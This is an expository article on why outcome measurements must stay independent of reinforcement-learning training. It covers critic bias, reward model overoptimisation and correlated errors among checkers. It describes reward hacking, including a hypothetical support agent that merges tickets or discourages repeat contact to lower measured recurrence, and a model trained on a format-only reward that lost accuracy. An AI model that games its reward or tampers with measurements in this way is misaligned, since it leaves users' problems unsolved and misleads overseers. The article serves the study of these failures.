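# Keeping the measurement of outcomes independent of a learning system's training

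## Actors, critics and outcome measurements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program's actions receive numerical scores, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have applied it to games, robots and communication networks, and more recently to language models, the text-writing programs behind chat assistants and coding agents. In each case, people want a result beyond a high score, such as a customer's problem being solved, and they measure outcomes to find out whether they got it. These measurements must stay independent of the training to show whether the system works, and they can lose that independence without anyone noticing.

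### How an actor learns from a critic

The actor, also called the policy, is the part of the system that chooses actions. At each step it receives the state s, which describes the current situation, and picks an action a with probability π(a|s). The actor's parameters θ determine these probabilities. After the action, the actor receives a reward r, a single number, and the situation changes to a new state s′. Training changes θ to increase the total reward over time. Designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

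Total reward is an awkward thing to learn from directly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the case of a robot that takes ten actions before it reaches a goal. A good total pushes up the probability of all ten, although some of them may have done nothing and one may have done harm that later steps repaired. The critic helps with this. It is a second learned component, usually a neural network, and it estimates V(s), the discounted reward still to come from state s if the actor carries on as it is. With that estimate the training procedure can score each step separately, by the temporal-difference error:

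δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action, and r + γV(s′) is the reward that arrived plus the estimate for the new state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had estimated. Both components then learn from the same δ:

critic: V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

actor: θ ← θ + β δ ∇ log π(a|s)

The step sizes α and β are small numbers, and moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) makes action a more likely. A positive δ therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative δ makes it less likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which gives the updates in this form, traces the two-part design to a pole-balancing system that Barto and colleagues built in 1983.

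In an exercise from Bista's book, V(s) is 5.0, r is 1.2, V(s′) is 4.5 and γ is 0.99. Then δ is 1.2 + 4.455 − 5.0 = 0.655, and the action becomes more likely. If the same action earns the same reward but ends the episode, the V(s′) term drops out because no further reward can come, and δ is 1.2 − 5.0 = −3.8. In the first calculation, 4.455 of the 5.655 points credited to the step come from the critic's own estimate.

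### Why their agreement is not outside evidence

Bista calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument", and one might hope to use it as one: if the critic forecasts high value and the actor then collects high reward, two components agree. But the only thing in these formulas that comes from outside the two components is r. Suppose that r = u + e, where u is what the step was really worth to the people who wanted the system and e is an error in the scoring. Both updates use only the sum. A fully trained critic has an average δ of zero in every state, which happens when V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′). Because rewards simply add up, the solution splits in two:

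V(s) = V_u(s) + V_e(s)

The first term is the future worth and the second is the future scoring error. A perfect critic predicts both, so its average prediction error δ is zero whether the worth u is rising or falling. This would be true even if the actor earned all its reward from the scoring error e.

More mathematical analysis of the training loop cannot show whether the reward measures the right outcome, as long as the reward stays inside the loop. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, study Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm that discourages large changes to the actor in any one update. The critic changes the signal that trains the actor, and changes in the actor's behavior change the target that the critic has to fit. Under strong assumptions, which by their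 own account do not cover unrestricted neural networks, they jointly bound how far the actor is from a point where small changes stop raising expected reward and how far the critic is from the smallest squared error it can achieve against summed rewards. The reward rule stays fixed, and the proof does not require it to be a good one, so the same guarantee would hold for a rule that scored the wrong thing.

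Critics remain useful for diagnosis. A wide gap between the critic's forecast and the reward suggests a problem in training, and Bista warns that a bad critic can make the actor "confidently wrong". Critics also make errors of their own, the best known being overestimation. Close agreement shows that the critic predicts the reward well, but whether the reward reflects the intended outcome has to be checked outside the training loop.

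### What plays each part in a language model

When developers train a language model this way, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward usually comes at the end, when a scorer grades the finished text. The scorer is often a judge, a language model that scores another model's work, but for code and mathematics it can be an automatic test.

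| Part | Training on a judge's scores | Training on automatic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The model that writes the reply | The model that writes the program |
| Reward | The judge's score | A number for passing the tests |
| Critic, if there is one | An extra output of the model that predicts the score | An extra output that predicts the test result |
| Outcome | Whether the reply helped the person | Whether the program works in use |

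*Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common way to turn a judge's verdict into a reward. The judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion from a list, and outputs True or False. The answer receives the weight the designers gave that criterion if the output is True and nothing if it is False, and the resulting number goes into the training algorithm. Automatic checking works in a similar way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a policy that samples responses, a verifier that assigns rewards, and a training rule that converts the rewards into a parameter update.

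The critic is optional, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces it with the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four had scored the same, the formula would give 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) lists several recent methods that bring critics back for long responses.

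Dropping the critic removes one component that could go wrong, but the group average is still computed from the same rewards. If each score is again written as u + e, an error that raises all four scores equally cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. Any error that favours some attempts over others remains and affects the actor's training. The average score on a team's charts still includes the equal error, so the charts can overstate the system's performance even when the error doesn't affect training.

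### An invented support desk

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language-model agent to answer its customers' support tickets. When a ticket closes, a judge reads the transcript and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which is the agent's reward. The company wants the customer's problem to go away, so the outcome is whether the problem returns within 14 days. The ticket system measures this by searching for a second ticket from the same customer about the same problem.

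A customer writes that her router loses its connection every evening. The critic estimates a final score of 0.6 from the complaint alone. The agent replies warmly, says that a restart usually fixes this, and closes the ticket. The judge gives the reply 0.9. If the whole reply counts as one action that ends the episode, δ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The update makes such replies more likely and raises the critic's estimate for such complaints. The router fails again on the ninth day, but neither formula includes that failure.

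Real systems also face a gap between the measured outcome and what the customer needs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose reward combines factual precision, checked against the sources that the agent retrieved, with coverage of verified claims from human operators. The agent's developers count the conversations that close without a human operator, but they monitor repeat contact separately because a closed conversation may not mean a solved problem. In a constructed scenario from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), success means a satisfaction score of 90 or more, and the agent's memory lists a success rate of 99.5% for giving refunds and 2% for explaining policy. The customer has only asked what the exchange policy is, but an agent that followed those figures would give a refund.

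The support desk example also shows why three terms should be kept distinct. The outcome is what happened in the world as a result of the agent's actions, in this case whether the router works. An outcome measurement is an instrument or procedure that records the outcome, with some error. The 14-day search, for example, misses customers who give up or telephone instead, and it may count a new fault as the old one. A training signal is any number used to change the system's parameters, including rewards, critic estimates and penalties. The judge's score is both a training signal and a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the outcome the company cares about.

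How people use a number determines whether it is a measurement or a training signal, and the recurrence rate could be both. It is held out as long as nobody uses it to change the agent's parameters or to choose between versions of the agent.

### Four ways to lose independence

The actor can tamper with the measurement, which means changing the measurement itself rather than the outcome it measures. Suppose the agent has permission to merge tickets. If the customer writes again and the agent merges her new ticket into the old one, the search finds no second ticket. A proper repair would also have changed the reading, so influencing the reading is a problem only when the agent does it by some means other than fixing the router. The agent doesn't have to intend to tamper. If transcripts that contain a merge happen to score slightly higher, the updates will make merging more common. There is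 a body of theory on when training favours tampering.

The outcome measurement can become part of the training update. For example, the team might notice that recurrence is a better guide than the judge's score and subtract a penalty from the reward for every ticket that comes back. This is reasonable and may well improve the agent, but it also rewards the actor for anything that lowers measured recurrence, including replies that discourage people from writing again. If the team instead retrains the judge on tickets that came back, recurrence still influences the actor through the judge's scores, even though it doesn't appear in the reward code.

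Developers can compromise an outcome measurement by using it to select versions, even though selection changes no parameters. If a manager compares twelve saved versions of the agent and ships the one with the lowest recurrence, that version will have won partly by luck, and its figure will tend to look better than its later performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to stand for), counts both checkpoint selection and analysts' repeated decisions among the ways information about an evaluation set reaches the training. According to the paper, showing people only averages does not fully solve the problem if the averages keep influencing which version they choose or when they stop.

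Finally, the measurement can share the errors of the trained components even when no path connects measurement and training. Suppose the company, to avoid the 14-day wait, has a second language model judge from the transcript whether the agent solved the problem. If both models give higher scores to a confident tone, regardless of whether the problem was solved, the new measurement will rise along with the reward. Research practice often comes close to this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge during training and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, only for evaluation. This keeps the evaluator out of the update, but the evaluator belongs to the same family as one of the training judges, and it grades the text of an answer rather than what the answer led to.

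Evidence from outside the transcript is better protected against this. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, reports that judges that read fixed logs often struggle with borderline cases, and describes a method that sends probes into the live environment to gather evidence. The survey still lists keeping a judge robust as an open problem when training continually optimizes against it. The 14-day search is crude by comparison, but it depends on what a customer does after the conversation ends.

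### Dividing outcomes between learning and checking

Outcomes are the company's best information about whether its agent works, so it has good reason to train on them. But outcomes used for training are no longer an independent check, so the company has to set some tickets aside for checking. Before training starts, it might randomly assign four-fifths of its customers to training and the rest to checking. It should split by customer rather than by ticket, because two tickets about the same router could otherwise put the same fault in both groups.

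Measuring recurrence only on the checking share makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the desk closes 1,000 tickets a fortnight and a tenth of the problems return. Measured on all 1,000 tickets, the recurrence rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Measured on the 200 tickets in the checking share, it has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A true fall from 10% to 8% would probably be detectable with all 1,000 tickets, but with 200 it would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. The company can wait to collect more data, but the agent may have changed by then.

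Developers already divide their evidence on a smaller scale. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) tests each agent on a development pack of 25 conversation turns containing traps, which produces a readiness score, and then on an exam pack of 10 turns with different traps. Only the exam pack determines whether the agent passes or fails. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reveals only some of the tests for a program and counts code as a hack if it passes those but fails the full suite. The revealed tests alone could not distinguish such code from an honest solution.

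However, new cases alone do not change how outcomes are measured. Both packs in the readiness evaluation come from the same test harness, so a blind spot in the harness would affect both. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the general point that fresh inputs can expose a system that has memorised its cases, but not one that has found a shortcut that fools the judge everywhere. If a support desk agent trained on recurrence among four-fifths of customers learns to discourage people from writing back, the measured recurrence rate will be low in the other fifth too. To catch this, the company needs a second measurement, such as telephoning a sample of customers to ask whether the router works, and it must keep the answers out of training.

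The division also gradually breaks down if the team looks at the checking share every fortnight and adjusts the agent accordingly, because that share then becomes part of the agent's training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends a final untouched set for this situation. The team can move a ticket from checking to learning at any time, but it cannot use that ticket to check an agent that has already learned from it.

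## Why a critic cannot vouch for the actor it trains

A critic that predicts the reward perfectly also predicts the scoring errors in it. Real critics add estimation errors, which do not cancel out because training steers the actor towards the actions the critic rates highest. Some of those actions are rated highly because the critic overestimates them.

### How picking the highest estimate creates a bias

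Suppose an agent can choose between ten actions, each worth exactly 0. The critic's estimate for each action is then pure error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The probability that all ten estimates are negative is only 1 in 1,024, so the highest is nearly always positive.

Its average follows from one observation: the highest of ten estimates lies below x only if all ten do. That has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error lies below x. With φ(x) for the bell curve itself, the average is

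E[max εᵢ] = ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

The critic therefore rates the chosen action at 1.54 on average, although the action is worth 0. This overestimate, called maximisation bias, grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred. It is also proportional to the size of the critic's errors.

Each of the ten estimates is correct on average. A team that tested this critic on randomly picked actions would find no bias, because the bias exists only on the actions the agent takes.

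A second opinion helps only as far as its errors differ. Call the first critic A, and let critic B have errors ηᵢ of the same size that correlate with A's by ρ:

ηᵢ = ρ εᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) ξᵢ

Here ξᵢ is noise independent of critic A. The agent chose its action using only ε, so this noise averages zero on the chosen action, and B's average rating is 1.54ρ. If the two critics' errors are fully independent, B's rating has no bias. If ρ is 0.6, B still rates the worthless action at 0.92 on average. That is 0.62 below A's average rating, so a team that treated B's ratings as the true values would estimate A's bias at 0.62 when it is 1.54.

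The bias also spreads from one estimate to the next. Q-learning, a method with no separate actor, stores an estimate Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s and moves it towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. An overestimate in the next state therefore becomes part of the target for the current state, and then spreads to earlier states. Van Hasselt (2010) showed this with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The player has 170 possible bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, and can also walk away for $0. With a discount factor of 0.95 and step sizes that shrank as 1/n, Q-learning's estimates for all the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updates. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, they were still all above $9.50. The estimates were so close together that an observer would have seen no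 outlier to suggest an error.

### The same bias with a separate actor

An actor that learns by small parameter changes never computes a maximum, so it might seem safe. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that under mild assumptions it is not. Their argument compares the actor after one small update on the critic's estimates (the trained actor) with the actor as it would be after one small update on the true values (the ideal actor):

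critic's estimate for the trained actor ≥ critic's estimate for the ideal actor

critic's estimate for the ideal actor ≥ true value of the ideal actor

true value of the ideal actor ≥ true value of the trained actor

The first line holds because the trained actor moved in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. The last holds because the ideal actor moved in the direction that raises the true value fastest. The middle line assumes that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the ideal actor's value. Together, the three lines imply that the critic's estimate for the trained actor is at least as high as that actor's true value. Each update may add only a little error, but training makes a bad action more frequent if the critic rates it highly, and the error can build up over many updates.

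To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained an established actor-critic algorithm on two simulated walking tasks. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the discounted rewards the actor collected over 1,000 episodes. The critic's estimates were clearly too high.

They exposed the error by running the actor and adding up its rewards, which did not require a better critic. Any team that can run enough episodes can do the same. At the support desk, the judge's average score for finished tickets is more reliable than the critic's forecast of those scores. But adding up rewards removes only the critic's errors. The judge's errors remain in every score, so the check would still miss an agent that had learned to get high scores while leaving routers broken.

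### Two critics and the data they share

Double Q-learning tries to get the independent second opinion. Van Hasselt's method keeps two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and at each step randomly picks one to update. When it picks Q_A, the update is

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)]

where a* is the action that Q_A rates highest in s′. One set of estimates picks the action and the other supplies its value. Each experience trains only one of them, and van Hasselt stresses that they must learn from separate experiences.

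This removes one bias but can introduce another, which can make an estimate a poor training target even when it measures the agent's performance correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. An agent that picks the action Q_A rates higher will pick the worse one about 24% of the time, so it earns 0.76 on average. Q_A's estimate for the chosen action averages 1.20, while Q_B's averages 0.76. Q_B's estimate therefore matches what the agent earns, but it is too low as a training target, which should be the value of the best action, 1.

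The separation gets weaker with neural networks. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) identifies three features of the original method: one function picks actions and another evaluates them, both functions learn and use each other's estimates, and each trains on its own data. Double DQN, the standard adaptation to neural networks, has only the first feature, and its second function is an older copy of the network it is meant to check. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the analogous design with a separate actor and found the copy too similar to the current network to offer much improvement.

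Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two real value functions on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, and compared the estimates with the agents' actual returns. Double DQN overestimated most, and two output layers on one shared network overestimated slightly less. Two separate networks overestimated far less and usually underestimated. The comparison between shared and separate networks is not quite fair, since the shared layers in effect train on batches twice as large, but it suggests that value functions with shared layers also share errors.

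Even the separate networks had much in common. Both started from identical parameters, because this improved performance in some games. Both also learned from the same store of past experience. The training procedure samples each experience about eight times, so most experiences probably trained both networks. A stricter version with two stores helped in some settings and hurt in others. The version with the shared network had the best median score, although it overestimated more than the separate networks did. A designer who wants a strong agent may therefore have good reason to accept correlated critics, even though the correlation makes them worse as a check.

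In the version of PPO that Su and colleagues analyse, the actor and critic both train several times on one stored batch of episodes, so both adapt to the same chance features of that batch. The analysis therefore needs a separate error term for the difference between the batch and what the current actor would do.

### What taking the lower estimate costs

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that their two critics were "not entirely independent". Each used the other's estimates in its targets, and both learned from the same store of experience. So in some states the second critic would rate the actor's choice even higher than the first did. Their algorithm, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), uses whichever estimate is lower:

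y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

The target y then cannot exceed the one a single critic would have given. TD3 outperformed the earlier algorithms on the benchmark tasks used in 2018.

The table shows the size of this effect for the ten worthless actions, giving average ratings when the true value is 0. The last column is for an action that the agent did not select for its high rating, such as one fixed in advance.

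| Correlation ρ between the critics' errors | Critic B's rating of the action A picked | Lower of the two ratings, same action | Lower of the two ratings, action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 1.28 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.00 |

When the two critics' errors are independent, the lower of their ratings is almost unbiased for the action the actor chooses. When the errors have a correlation of 0.6, using the lower rating only reduces the chosen action's rating from 0.92 to 0.81, and it underrates the fixed action by 0.36. Taking the minimum can therefore leave ratings too high where the actor has exploited the critics' errors and too low everywhere else.

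Underestimates do less damage in training than overestimates because the actor avoids actions with low ratings, so the error tends not to spread. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation for this reason. Later work has tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3, addresses its underestimation, and describes an earlier method that mixes the minimum of the two critics' estimates with their average. But underestimation still makes the critic a biased judge of the actor, because its ratings are too low by an unknown amount.

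None of these designs changes the reward. If r contains a scoring error e, both critics learn to predict e, even if they train on separate data. For that part of the error, ρ is 1, so the last row of the table applies.

### Reward models under optimisation

In many language-model systems, r itself comes from a learned network called a reward model. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person marks the better of two replies, then use its score as the reward. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The ten-action calculation applies here, with replies in place of actions. If ten draft replies to the router customer are equally useless, the winning reply's score is still, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above its true worth.

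Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops as selection gets stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

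They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. In both formulas, the α term produces the early gain and the β term eventually pulls the score down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

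The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell, so nobody could have found the gold score's peak from the proxy alone. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at the same KL distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Maximisation bias explains only part of the curve. Suppose that replies differ in true worth with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The reply with the highest proxy score out of ten then averages 2.18 on the proxy and 1.09 in true worth. Half of the apparent gain is real, and stronger selection would keep adding to the real gain. Gao and colleagues make this argument in general form and conclude that such independent noise cannot make true worth decline. They attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained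 on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Optimisation pushes the language model towards such replies, so a proxy's accuracy on ordinary replies is weak evidence of its accuracy on the replies it will end up scoring.

The study's gold model is itself a reward model of the same general design as the proxies, and its scores may differ from what people want. The team also thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

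### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores but could not state a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons and allow a KL of at most K. Only a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the original model then satisfies

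gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula limits the gain in two ways. A language model that stays within K of one that chooses blindly can gain at most σ√(2K). The gain also cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant reply in the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, increasing it lets the model's behaviour change more without providing more evidence to guide it.

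The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score over a range of n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than 99.2% suggests. The slow growth is well supported either way. If the ceiling is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about a quarter.

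The experiment used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled replies, with no human preferences and no actual training of the language model. It also used the gold model to locate each peak. A company that sets K for its own agent has no gold model, so it needs some measurement of outcomes to find out which side of the peak it is on.

### A perfect reward and a worse model

The same failure can occur without any learned critic or reward model. In one small experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model, on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between two tags. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the tags were there. The share of replies with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured on the last number in each reply, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

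A critic added to this run would have learned to predict a reward of 1, correctly. The reward also stopped providing a signal, because GRPO learns only from differences between the scores in a group, so further training could not restore the accuracy. In a separate run, the researcher combined accuracy and format in the reward, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format from 0.390 to 0.838.

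Another run is closer to what a careful team might do, because it rewarded correct answers. The scoring program counted an answer only if it stood between the tags. The use of tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, so the program found answers that it had previously missed, and the accuracy it measured rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Two other measures showed much smaller gains in mathematics. Scoring the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 0.265 before training and 0.282 after. A separate language-model judge, which read 50 replies from each model, gave 0.460 before and 0.480 after, a difference of one reply.

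These results come from a single random seed and a very small model, and the final comparison uses only 50 problems. The collapse under the format reward is the best supported of the results, since accuracy was 0.060 or below at all five checks during training. Side effects may well differ in larger models. When the researcher rewarded a correct number anywhere in the reply, the half-billion-parameter model almost stopped using the tags, while a model three times its size used them more often than before.

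## Why separately built checkers miss the same errors

Two critics inside one training loop share data, rewards and often their starting parameters, so we should expect them to share errors. A team might instead use a second checker built elsewhere, such as another company's language model. A checker can be anything that passes or fails a case, including a judge, a test program or a person reading transcripts. Building checkers separately helps, but usually much less than people expect, because some cases are hard for every checker.

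### How often two checkers miss together

Suppose that each checker misses a share p of the bad cases, meaning that it passes a case it should have failed. Let X be 1 when the first checker misses and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the second. Both miss when XY is 1. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

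P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of bad cases, both miss 1% when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. If each checker misses a bad case with probability p, the chance that the second misses a case the first has missed is p + ρ(1 − p). When ρ is 0.5, that chance is 55%, although the second checker misses only 10% of bad cases overall.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
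|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.109% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.505% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A given correlation between checkers raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when each checker rarely misses. If the miss rate p is small, p² is much smaller, so the joint rate is close to p² only if the correlation ρ is also tiny. At a miss rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about eleven times as common as they would be if the checkers erred independently.

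To estimate ρ, a team needs some cases where it knows the truth from a source other than its checkers, because the rate at which the checkers disagree does not determine ρ. If two checkers each miss a fraction p of bad cases and both miss a fraction j, they disagree on a fraction 2(p − j). A disagreement rate of 9% could come from two checkers that each miss 10% and both miss 5.5%, or from two that each miss 5% and both miss 0.5%.

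### Hard cases make isolated builders fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification without contacting each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, combining three or five ordinary programs would make a very reliable system.

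Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why isolation does not deliver this. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on x. Now pick two programmers at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

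where p is the average of θ. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint failure rate is never below p², and it equals p² only if practically every input is equally difficult. Comparing this with the earlier formula gives ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)).

Suppose that programs are written without copying, that 10% of inputs each make half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as high, and the correlation ρ between their failures is about 0.47.

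Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, so they made up a distribution to see how much variation in θ could matter. In it, programs failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input made more than a tenth of programs fail. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the majority's failure probability below one in a billion, but with this distribution it took seventeen. Adding programs can also make the majority less reliable on inputs where most programs fail. If each of three programs has a 60% chance of failing on such an input, the majority fails 64.8% of the time.

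At the support desk, the hard cases might be tickets where the customer writes "thanks, it works now" and the router fails a week later. The transcript contains no trace of the fault, so any judge that reads only the transcript will probably pass the ticket, no matter who built the judge.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, aircraft and railway engineers were using paired programs. Some engineers also proposed testing two programs against each other and counting every agreement as correct, which makes sense only if the two very rarely make the same error.

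Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, decided whether to launch an interceptor, and reported 240 intermediate results. The students were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

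Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on fewer than 130. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures for that pair would have been less than one.

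Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these angles. Yet the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this fault made programs fail together on only eight cases. Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed together from faults that looked unrelated. Reading two checkers' code or designs is therefore a poor way to judge whether they are independent, and one has to compare their failures instead.

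Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the specification was only six pages long and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

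Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first published. They pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults but had not reported a test of whether failures coincided. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 simulated inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

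This second experiment largely rules out sloppy student work as the explanation for the first result. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, since all these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. In their data, the average program failed 7 times in 10,000 and the average majority of three failed 0.4 times. That is an improvement of about 17-fold, but it would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached much the same view in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found that diverse versions give some gain in reliability, that people disagree about how much, and that nobody can safely assume independence.

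### Two studies of language models

Language models have made it easier to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the technique again. Language models have also made it easier to build extra checkers, so we can ask about checkers, as with programs, whether separately built ones make the same mistakes.

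In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm and 349 models and 12,032 questions on HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

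In a regression on Helm and HuggingFace data, models from different developers agreed on their errors only slightly less often than models from the same developer. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the regression estimates that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more often than two average models.

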